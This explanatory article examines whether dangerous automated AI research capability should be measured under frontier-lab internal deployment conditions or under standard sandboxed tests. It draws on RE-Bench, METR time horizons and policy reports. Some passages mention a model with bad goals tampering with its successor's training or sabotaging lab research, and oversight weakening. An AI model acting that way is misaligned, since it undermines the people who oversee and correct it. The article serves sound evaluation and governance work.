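# Internal lab deployment as the baseline for measuring dangerous automated AI research capability

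## What a test of AI research ability measures, and under what conditions

Automated AI research is scientific and engineering work, done wholly or partly by AI systems, that improves AI systems. Companies, independent evaluators and governments want to know how much of this work current models can do. Most tests of this ability give a model a set task and a set budget in a closed computing environment. They are meant to predict work inside frontier labs, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general models. The model used there may be newer than the one tested and may have far more computing power, access to private code and help from staff. Researchers disagree about whether a test should copy those conditions and how much it matters when it does not.

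### Why companies and governments test for it

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, describe a worrying feedback loop. AI systems that do research well enlarge a lab's effective workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. Software makes the loop quick because a lab can put an improved model to work almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once models reach expert level at running costs like today's, a single developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that labs now employ. In the extreme case, which the paper's title calls an intelligence explosion, years of advances would take months or less.

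Much of the danger is that AI could speed up threats more than defenses. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Oversight could also weaken, because researchers who hand over most of their work may lose the expertise to notice problems, and a model with bad goals could tamper with the training of its successor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for governments, likewise links progress in automating AI research to scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues think that productivity gains so far fall short of what an intelligence explosion would need but that newer systems are probably getting close, which would make early warning valuable.

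AI companies have written the ability to automate or accelerate AI research into their safety policies. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects some of the wording, which ranges from a model's ability to accelerate AI research in general to its ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists the capability to automate AI research among its sources of systemic risk. Labs are also trying to build the capability that their policies cover. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set internal goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028.

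AI research also involves several kinds of work, which complicates any test of it. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and the work they described fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging. They thought choosing a research direction would be much harder to automate, and although it took relatively little of their time, it mattered greatly to a project's success. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and have little on generating ideas or deciding which to pursue.

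### Affordances, sandboxes and internal use

What a model achieves depends partly on its affordances, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" available to an AI system. For a research task, these are mainly computing power, time, tools, code, data, internet access and human help. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says that a system's capabilities have some absolute limit, and that how near it gets to that limit depends partly on its affordances. For instance, a model that writes good code but has no means of running it cannot find its mistakes by testing it. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the code requires companies to consider a model's affordances, such as its access to tools, alongside its capabilities when they identify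 risks.

A sandboxed evaluation is a test in a closed computing environment with a fixed task, budget and scoring rule. An upper-bound setting deliberately gives a model generous affordances to find the most it could do. A test can be both, since a tester can seal off the environment and still allow the model an enormous budget inside it. Open internet access alone doesn't make a test an upper-bound setting, because the test can still restrict the model in every other respect.

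Internal deployment is a company's use of its own models for its own work, often before the public can use them or without any public release. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues, writing for the AI safety lab Apollo Research, could find no public evidence of which affordances labs gave their models internally. They suggested that these might conceivably include large computing clusters, the company's code, its internal tools and databases, other AI agents, and perhaps even the weights (the learned numbers) of the model itself and its successors. Somewhat more is known now. By September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues could report that research staff at leading companies delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all their coding.

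### One sandboxed evaluation, step by step

A good example of such a test is *RE-Bench*, a benchmark released in November 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. To find out whether AI agents could do the work of expert research engineers, Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave agents and people the same problems under the same conditions.

They built seven environments, each a small piece of machine-learning engineering with a number to improve. METR's Neev Parikh discussed them on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, which sorts them into three types:

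- **Running time.** One task is to speed up a program that trains language models. Another is to write a faster kernel, a small program that runs directly on a graphics chip.
- **Loss**, the measure of a model's prediction errors. The tasks are to repair a model with a corrupted embedding (the part that turns words into numbers), to use small experiments to predict good settings for a larger training run, and to build a language model without some of the usual mathematical operations.
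- **Win rate.** One task is to train the small, old model GPT-2 to answer questions. The other is to write the surrounding prompts and code that let a model solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust.

Each participant, human or AI, began with a working but mediocre solution, a machine with one to six H100s (Nvidia chips for training and running AI models) and a way to score progress. They then repeatedly changed the code, ran it and looked at the result. Seconds of running time and units of loss cannot be compared directly, so Wijk and colleagues converted every raw score to a common scale, on which the starting solution scores 0 and their own strong reference solution scores 1.

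Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%, so the problems were feasible in a working day and left plenty of room for higher scores. The AI models tested were mainly OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each ran in two different scaffolds, which are the software around a model that lets it issue commands, read the output and continue.

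To compare AI agents with human experts at different time budgets, the researchers fixed a total number of hours, which could cover one attempt or several, and counted only the best result. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

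The reversal happened because agents gained an early lead from speed and volume, while people started slowly but kept improving. Agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most of their submissions scored close to zero, but occasionally one was excellent. On the kernel problem, both models produced solutions that beat those of all nine experts who tried it. The 32-hour figure is the best of several separate eight-hour attempts by different experts, so it shows what a small group of people could do in a day. No one worked for 32 hours, and RE-Bench did not test how either side would do on a single week-long project.

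These results are long out of date as a measure of current models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page tabulates later runs on the same seven environments from METR's published logs, scoring each run as a pass or fail. On that scoring, o1-preview succeeded in about 1% of runs and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 8% and 9%. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026, succeeded in 97%. This scoring differs from the 2024 scale, so the percentages can't be converted into multiples of a human score, but a test that a model passes 97% of the time can no longer distinguish between strong models. METR has moved on to longer, more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

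### A score belongs to a model and its conditions

The reversal between two hours and 32 is relevant to more than the models tested. Whether agents or experts were better at research engineering in late 2024 depends on how many hours they had. A benchmark score describes a model together with the conditions of the test, and changing one condition turned the agents' fourfold lead into a twofold deficit. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn more generally that results can depend on how the tester sets up the task and the scaffold, which makes scores from different set-ups hard to compare.

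Testing people and machines under equal conditions is also a choice. Wijk and colleagues reasoned that if agents do significantly worse than experts with the same resources, they probably cannot automate the experts' work. This is a sensible first screen, but a lab has no reason to keep resources equal. Wijk and colleagues also note that running a model costs very little compared with an expert's time. An agent that does worse than an expert in the same number of hours could still be worth running a thousand times if the best result is easy to pick out. RE-Bench used its scoring rule to pick the best result. In much real research, identifying the good result is a large part of the job, so extra attempts may help much less.

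A lab differs from a sandbox in more than hours of work. The table compares the RE-Bench conditions with those a model may meet in internal deployment.

| Condition | In RE-Bench | Inside a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Public models | The newest models, sometimes months before release |
| Inference budget (tokens or money spent on running the model) | The same total hours as the human experts | As much as the lab chooses to spend |
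| Computing power for experiments | One machine with 1–6 H100s | A share of the clusters that train the lab's models |
| Code | A short starting solution | The company's private code base |
| Tools | A scaffold and a way to score progress | Internal tools, databases and other AI agents |
| Staff help | None | Researchers who set the task, review the work and step in |
| Length of project | Up to eight hours per human attempt | Days to months, often with goals that shift |

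Model versions can differ in safety training as well as release date. As Stix and colleagues note, labs experiment with models that lack the public product's safety training, and because safeguards often reduce capability, the internal version may be more capable for that reason alone.

The conditions in the right-hand column can make research harder as well as easier. More computing power for experiments should help, and so should a colleague who spots a wrong turn. A huge private code base might hold the answer to a problem or might just be confusing. One job that Owen's interviewees described was organising training across many machines, which becomes vital at large computing budgets. Many details of that job are missing from models' training data. Long projects also bring difficulties that a sandbox removes. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their environments were smaller in scope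 than real research engineering, with clearer objectives and quicker feedback. A sandbox therefore removes some of the help and some of the difficulty, and nobody can tell from the list alone which effect is larger.

Staff help raises a further difficulty because it changes what the test measures. RE-Bench measured agents working alone. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI systems may better reflect how AI will enter research, and would compare such teams with people alone and with AI alone. Five of Owen's eight interviewees, asked in 2024 how they would design an evaluation, proposed measuring how much more productive researchers become with AI tools. This has to be measured inside an organisation as it works. METR has begun to do so in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studies the company's own rate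 of progress.

Before a company or government can judge whether a model's research ability has become dangerous, someone must choose the reference conditions for testing it. One view, the lab baseline, is that the reference should be the tools and resources a model has inside a frontier lab, since a dangerous speed-up would begin there. A second view favors standard tests outside the lab, because outsiders can repeat them and compare models from different companies. A third view is that the choice matters less than either side supposes, because scarce computing power for experiments, slow training runs and tasks that are hard to automate will limit the pace of AI progress whatever a model scores.

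## The case for using conditions inside the lab as the baseline

Frontier labs already have the researchers, the computing clusters and the newest models. Supporters of the lab baseline conclude that a test of AI research ability should be a guide to what a model can do there. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm people fear is AI progress too fast for safety research and public institutions to keep up with.
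2. Frontier labs are the organisations best placed to cause it.
3. Labs use their best models for AI research first, often before the public can use them.
4. Inside a lab, those models have affordances that sandboxes lack, such as private code, far more computing power and help from staff.
5. Those affordances raise what the models achieve.
6. A model's result in a sandbox can therefore fall below a danger line that the same model has already crossed in use.

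Premises 1 to 3 are about the world, covering what the danger is, who could cause it and how companies behave. Premise 4 is mostly about the world too, but it also needs a comparison with existing tests. Premise 5 and the conclusion are about measurement, specifically how much a model's results change with the conditions. Premise 5 is the most open to doubt, because it is easy to show that labs have more resources than testers but much harder to show that a model does better research with them.

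A sandbox result can mislead, but it doesn't always. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can complete half of a set of research tasks, and lab conditions raise a model's success rate by 15 percentage points. A model that completes 40% of the tasks in a sandbox would complete 55% in the lab, so the sandbox result would be falsely reassuring. If the model completed only 10% in the sandbox, it would reach 25% in the lab, still well below the threshold. The choice of baseline therefore matters most for models near a threshold. If lab conditions lowered the success rate, perhaps because the company's code confused the model, the sandbox could produce a false alarm.

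### How the argument developed

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued that a powerful model can endanger the public while a company is only storing it or using it internally. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals and sabotage the company's research. Many labs' safety policies at the time centered on testing a model just before its public release, which is too late to prevent any of these. METR compared this approach to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because the main danger from those products is to the customer. It wanted labs to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast a model's capabilities before training it.

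METR's argument was about when to test. METR did not claim that testers underestimate models by giving them too few resources, and faster AI progress was not among the three harms it listed. A lab could have followed its advice by running a small sandboxed test a week before staff began using a model. Under the lab baseline, both the timing and the conditions of the test should match internal use.

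Three months later, Stix and colleagues set out how those conditions might differ. They separated three features of internal deployment:

- **The system itself.** The internal version may have weaker safeguards than the public product, as well as wider affordances.
- **Privileged access.** Some people can use the model before anyone outside can. They may be the whole company, a few teams or a handful of leaders, and other AI systems may also have access.
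- **Privileged application.** The company puts the model to work on its most valuable tasks. The model might answer an employee's occasional questions, take over part of a project, or work independently in place of whole teams.

The valuable tasks inside a lab include much more than writing code. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists generating training data, evaluating models, doing safety research and maintaining core infrastructure among them. An outside test of the public model may not reproduce any of these tasks.

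Stix and colleagues also explained why labs would probably use their best models for AI research first, which is premise 3. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers. A company that could multiply them with AI might gain far more than it would by selling access to the model, and selling access would also help its competitors. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes a similar argument based on competition, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude".

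An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic then decided against a general commercial release. Its stated reason was the model's hacking ability, but Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may in future hold back models because those models speed up AI research, which would widen the gap between what staff use and what outsiders can test.

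In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed workshop on automated AI research with people from frontier labs, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is but broadly agreed that it is possible and worth preparing for now. The paper describes automated AI research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise". Progress could accelerate enormously in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside it. Test results might then be one of the few warnings available to outsiders, so a misleadingly low result would be harmful.

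The workshop also produced reasons for premise 2, that labs are best placed to cause the speed-up. These reasons hold even if everyone has the same model. Lab staff know their own models well and can choose tasks that suit the models. They also tend to tailor new models to AI research, because that is the work they know best. Toner and colleagues add that if AI research becomes highly automated, how far an organisation can accelerate it will probably depend heavily on access to computing power. More computing power lets a lab run more automated researchers at once or run them faster. A competitor with the same model but weaker staff and fewer chips would accelerate its research less.

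METR has since gained the kind of access that its 2025 post implied someone should have. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Do lab conditions raise performance?

Few people would dispute premise 4, that labs give models things a sandbox lacks. Testers can't easily supply those things. According to Toner and colleagues, a realistic test of higher-level research would probably need the code for training and running models, large datasets and records of past experiments. The best way to get these would be to copy a real working environment, but companies keep theirs private, and a model may have already seen a public one in training. The software around the model is also likely to be worse outside the lab. In guidelines on testing for autonomous abilities, METR (2024) supplied some basic agent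 software but expected labs to have significantly better versions.

Premise 5 requires a mechanism as well as a difference in resources. One plausible mechanism is that lab staff make up for a model's weaknesses. Toner and colleagues order AI research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and generating ideas, to setting strategy. A model that engineers well but chooses poor research directions might achieve little alone. In a lab, a senior researcher can choose the direction and leave the engineering to the model, so the weakness matters less.

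Accounts from the workshop are consistent with this. One successful machine-learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier lab described using internal tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments (the practice settings in which a model learns from rewards), far more than he could have made himself.

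These anecdotes are weak evidence for the premise because both compare a model with an unaided person, not the same model inside and outside lab conditions. Skill at choosing tasks is a real advantage that a sandbox leaves out, but success on "well-chosen" tasks is weak evidence of how a model would perform on the rest of the job.

Sandbox results may also overstate what a model can do inside the lab. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that some benchmarks use material from public websites, which may have leaked into a model's training data and inflated its scores. The model would lose that advantage on private code. They also doubt that benchmark gains translate directly into productivity, because AI can be hard to fit into real work. Toner and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI tools slowed down experienced software developers, although it used models from early 2025, which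 are far weaker than today's.

Delaney and colleagues write that public benchmarks may not capture how capable a model is in the code and infrastructure it actually has access to. The benchmarks could overstate or understate that capability. To find out, they would have companies report what fraction of software engineering tasks a model can solve in the company's own code. They admit that this fraction is hard to define, because someone has to decide how to count and weight the tasks, and how much human review a model can receive before its work no longer counts as autonomous.

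How much human review to allow depends on what the danger line measures. If a researcher catches and corrects a model's mistake, the lab still makes faster progress. That result counts in full if the danger line is about the pace of progress, but much less if it is about a model's ability to replace a researcher entirely. Premise 5 is therefore easier to defend when the danger line concerns the lab's output than when it concerns what the model can do alone.

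### How the lab baseline differs from an upper-bound setting

The lab baseline has a different purpose from an upper-bound setting, which is the most generous test possible. The two can sound alike because labs have so much computing power.

METR's 2024 guidelines show how a tester might work towards an upper bound on what a model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, including changes that lab employees might make. The tester first gives the model basic extra training for following instructions and using tools, along with the best software available. The tester then sorts the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them. Some are spurious, such as when a bug cuts off the task instructions or the model submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. The tester can fix these and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Other failures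 are real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. The tester tries to reduce these on a separate set of practice tasks, but does not correct any that appear in the final test.

Even this doesn't produce a true upper bound on capability. METR acknowledged that it is hard to rule out that a cleverer prompt or a better tool would reveal more capability, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

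The lab baseline describes ordinary practice in the labs that matter, where conditions that look extravagant to an outside tester may be typical. An agent in RE-Bench had at most six H100 GPUs. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* records that OpenAI's goal was to run its automated research intern on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. This was a goal, and the GPUs would presumably be shared among many copies of the model and their experiments, so the figure doesn't show how many a single project would get. Still, an outside tester could give a model ten times as many GPUs as RE-Bench did, consider the test generous and remain far below what a lab could provide.

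An upper-bound setting can also exceed ordinary practice. A tester might spend a very large sum on one problem to see whether a model can solve it at all, but a lab would be unlikely to spend that much on every routine experiment. Labs may also restrict their models, for instance by requiring a person to approve certain actions. A tester who wants to apply the lab baseline therefore needs to know a lab's usual budgets, tools and permissions, and can't make up for not knowing them by using a larger budget.

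Those facts also go out of date. Delaney and colleagues note that internal models often change quickly through short-lived variants, and that many small changes can add up to a system notably riskier than the one the company assessed. They recommend reporting on internal risks every three months even when no single change seems important. A description of lab conditions would need similarly regular updates.

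### Why misuse by outsiders calls for a different setting

The argument for the lab baseline applies only to the threat of dangerous automated AI research. A more modest test setting may be right for other threats, such as a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack. A criminal with only public access has to work with the released model's safeguards, any usage limits the company sets, and limited money and skill. A test with a lab's resources would measure abilities that the criminal could never reach. METR agreed in its 2025 post that testing before release can prevent many harms of this kind, and it did not want labs to stop such testing.

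A tester usually has the advantage over an amateur who might misuse a model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) observes that evaluators can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can, and may have access to versions without safety training. If a well-equipped tester fails to get dangerous help from a model, an amateur will probably fail too. But for AI research, the users who matter are the lab's own researchers, who have better tools, more computing power and more experience with the model than the tester does. The tester's failure therefore gives much less reassurance about what the lab could achieve.

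Some cases fall in between. An evaluator may not match the resources of a national government. Someone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards and use it without the company's limits, but would still lack the lab's staff and probably its computing power. The right test conditions therefore depend on who would use the model and for what, and one model may need testing under several sets of them.

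The European Union's Code of Practice contains a version of this principle. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use methods that match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the context in which the companies expect the model to be used. For automated AI research, that context is often the company's own operations.

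### What evidence would defeat the argument

The most direct evidence would come from a lab giving the same model the same research tasks twice, once in a sandbox and once with the company's code, tools and usual budget. If the model did no better with the lab's resources, premise 5 would fail for those tasks, and the conclusion would fail with it. One such result on simple coding problems wouldn't settle much, because the supposed benefits of a lab are greatest on long and poorly defined projects.

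The effect of staff help should be measured separately. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose a comparison of AI systems alone, people alone and mixed teams that would do this, with rules set in advance for how people in the mixed teams may step in. If mixed teams did no better than AI systems alone, staff help would not be raising performance. If they did no better than people alone, the AI would be adding nothing even under favorable conditions, and the fear of acceleration would look weaker. These experiments are expensive because they require skilled researchers. The results would also depend on the researchers' expertise and the choice of tasks, since teams have an advantage on ambiguous projects and AI systems working alone have one on well-defined projects.

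The argument would also matter much less in practice if lab conditions turned out to raise scores by roughly the same amount every time. Its premises would still hold, and the lab would still be the reference condition, but testers could keep using cheap sandboxed tests and add a safety margin instead of testing in the lab.

The other premises are open to challenge too:

- **Premise 1, that faster progress is the harm.** Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider it unclear whether acceleration would be bad overall. If defenses reliably arrived before threats, missing a speed-up would matter less.
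- **Premise 2, that labs are best placed to cause it.** This would fail if small groups with public models and modest hardware began to match the labs' rate of progress.
- **Premise 3, that labs use their best models first.** This would fail if companies released models as soon as their own staff could use them. The argument would lose some force but could still rest on differences in code, tools and computing power.
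- **Premise 4, that lab models have affordances sandboxes lack.** Company records could undermine this by showing that models receive small budgets and few permissions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend tracking both how companies distribute computing power and which actions AI systems may take without human approval.

Finding no measurable acceleration inside labs would be less direct evidence against the argument, because a model could do much better research under lab conditions while something else held back overall progress.

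Toner and colleagues found that people on each side of the wider debate about automated AI research could explain away contrary evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, people expecting slow progress could see a sign of limited intelligence, while people expecting fast progress could blame the software tools and predict a quick improvement. Supporters of the lab baseline could likewise explain away a disappointing comparison by saying that the lab had not yet given the model the right tools. To make premise 5 testable, they would have to specify beforehand which affordances they mean, which tasks they expect the model to do better on, and by how much.

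## The case for standard tests outside the lab

Conditions inside a lab are an awkward baseline because they differ between companies and keep changing. Anthropic's code, clusters and staff are unlike OpenAI's, and neither company will have the same ones next year. A tester who copied one lab perfectly would learn only about that lab at that time. The rival view is that testers should give every model the same tasks, tools and inference budget, and publish the details. No lab works under exactly those conditions, but if two models get different scores under them, the most likely explanation is that one model is better.

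### Comparing models and checking the results

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt at such a comparison. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR runs a model on many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

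Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If h were four hours and β were 1, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

METR has placed models from 2019 onwards on this scale, which lets people make forecasts precise enough to check. In January 2026, shortly before joining METR, Cotra made a median forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model ten weeks older. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

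Outsiders can also check standard tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data, and critics have made good use of them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human completion times come from about three people per task, most of whom METR found through its employees' professional networks. On a set of problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the people it had hired to provide those times. Witkin answers the common defense that a constant error would shift every time horizon equally and leave the growth rate unchanged by arguing that the errors probably aren't constant.

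The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested much of this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, but the public data couldn't be used to test this. METR's growth rate therefore looks more reliable than its time horizons, which is a problem for anyone who wants to set a danger threshold at a particular time horizon.

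Nobody outside could have done the same for METR's study of Anthropic because, as METR disclosed, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Openness has a drawback, though, because a model may have seen public solutions in training. Witkin notes that about a third of the tasks in METR's main collection had such solutions. A tester can keep tasks secret to prevent this, but then outsiders can check only the analysis and can't run the test.

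### Separating the model from the organisation

If a lab's research speeds up after its staff get a new model, the cause may be the model, but it may also be new chips, better data or a good year of hiring. A sandboxed test holds these other factors constant.

Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic from then on. It also asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while the company was developing the model. Giving the model tasks is a direct way to investigate the first question. Answering the second means separating AI's contribution from everything else that changed during that period.

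Even in a sandbox, a model's performance depends partly on its scaffold. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a move from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under Vivaria. GPT-4o's estimated time horizon was 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 minutes under Inspect. But testers could find and measure this effect, which is much harder in internal deployment, where a company of several thousand people acts as the scaffold.

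Supporters of the lab baseline can reply that the danger comes from the model and the organisation together, so testing the model alone measures the wrong thing. That is a good reply if the aim is to learn how fast one company is moving. It is weaker if a company must decide whether a particular model needs stronger safeguards, or if a government wants to compare models from two companies, because both need to know what the model itself contributes.

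### Getting results before wide use

Internal use can provide evidence only after staff have used a model, and by then a dangerous speed-up may have begun. A sandboxed test needs a working model and a few days. METR had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model) and tested it on five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

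METR used the same task to test Claude Mythos 5.2. By 23 September 2026, almost seven weeks before the model's release, METR (2026) had concluded that the model was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose answers a program can check. METR's study from inside Anthropic, which covered the same version of the model, came out six weeks after that judgement.

METR gave up depth to make these judgements quickly. It refers readers to the later study for its broader understanding, because that study rests on much more internal information. The quick judgements also drew on more than outside tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and used its own tests as a supplement.

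A lab can also let its staff use a model for weeks before an outside tester sees it. Standard tests make earlier testing possible, but the argument from timing works only if companies test before wide internal use, as METR urged in 2025.

### METR's capability update of November 2026

The best current example of standard testing is METR's update of 20 November 2026, in which Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on work relevant to AI research. METR's previous set had 228 tasks, mostly in software. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. By January 2026, the newest models could do most of the set. For the update, METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended tasks.

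*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean roughly tenfold growth per year.

METR also compared models with skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, such as making a program as fast or accurate as possible. The models usually matched or beat the people. Two years earlier, in RE-Bench, experts still did better when they had enough time. The newer comparison is in one way stronger evidence than the time horizons, because nobody has to guess how long a task would take.

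Models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations that its own researchers could use, and METR staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if a design can be barely acceptable and still not worth using. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

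An earlier test found a similar weakness. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Owen's interviewees expected these decisions to be the hardest to automate. A test of coding problems alone would have missed the weakness and made the model look closer to replacing a researcher than it was.

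Progress on coding may be a poor guide to progress on judgement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes the fields suitable for both standard tests and reinforcement learning. Labs therefore tend to concentrate training on the work that is easiest for outsiders to measure.

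### Why measurement is getting harder

METR has been running out of tasks that the best models fail. A time horizon is estimated by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures, and without failures there is little to show where the model's ability ends. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also start to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

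The tests of Mythos 5 had the same problem. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability, but the model did too well for METR to set one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tests alone were not enough to support that judgement, so METR also drew on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

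Harder tasks are expensive to make, and measuring their difficulty costs even more. Having two specialists attempt each of 40 tasks lasting 30 hours would mean paying for 2,400 hours of skilled work. Faisal notes that most of the human times in METR's new set are estimates, so the longest time horizons depend heavily on how well people can guess how long untimed tasks take.

Judgement tasks have a different problem, because an expert must read and score each answer. METR has only a few of these tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve. METR's Matt Putz said such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

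The argument from comparability is weaker because testers must replace tasks that are no longer useful, and the new tasks change the scale. When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR could connect the two scales by rerunning some old models on the new tasks, but companies had withdrawn others. It is easy to compare two models tested in the same month on the same tasks, but comparisons across several years are much less reliable.

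### What tests of public models miss

A test of public models cannot include unreleased ones, and METR's results page warns that even public models may be measured late or not at all. If unreleased models were only a few weeks ahead, the trend in public models would have the right shape but lag slightly.

Public models alone may also give the wrong picture of the shape of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, looks at Anthropic's models on a capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. With the most recent unreleased models included, the estimated rate of improvement is about 1.9 times that of an earlier period, rather than about 1.7, though this difference is small compared with the uncertainty in such estimates. He says that from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when the Mythos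 models arrived, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that hard to maintain. The distinction matters because a one-off jump and a lasting acceleration call for very different responses.

Tests of public models also provide little information about how labs use them. They don't measure how many copies a company runs, what permissions those copies have or how well its staff direct them.

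### Whether a generous sandbox or a safety margin can fill the gap

An outside tester can supply some of a lab's advantages. They could pay for more inference and chips, build better scaffolds, let several agents work together, or hire experienced researchers to help the model under written rules. Anyone with enough money could repeat such a test, so it would keep most of the benefits of a standard one.

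Even under generous conditions, a test outside the lab would lack the lab's private code and, unless the company cooperated, its unreleased models. Such conditions also don't help when the tasks are too easy. The 38 tasks for Mythos 5 weren't hard enough to reveal the model's limit, and a larger budget would have made this problem worse.

Testers can also add a safety margin by treating a model as more capable than its score indicates. Suppose a company sets its danger line at a time horizon of 40 hours, and a tester believes lab conditions at most double a model's time horizon. The tester would then treat a sandbox result of 20 hours as crossing the line.

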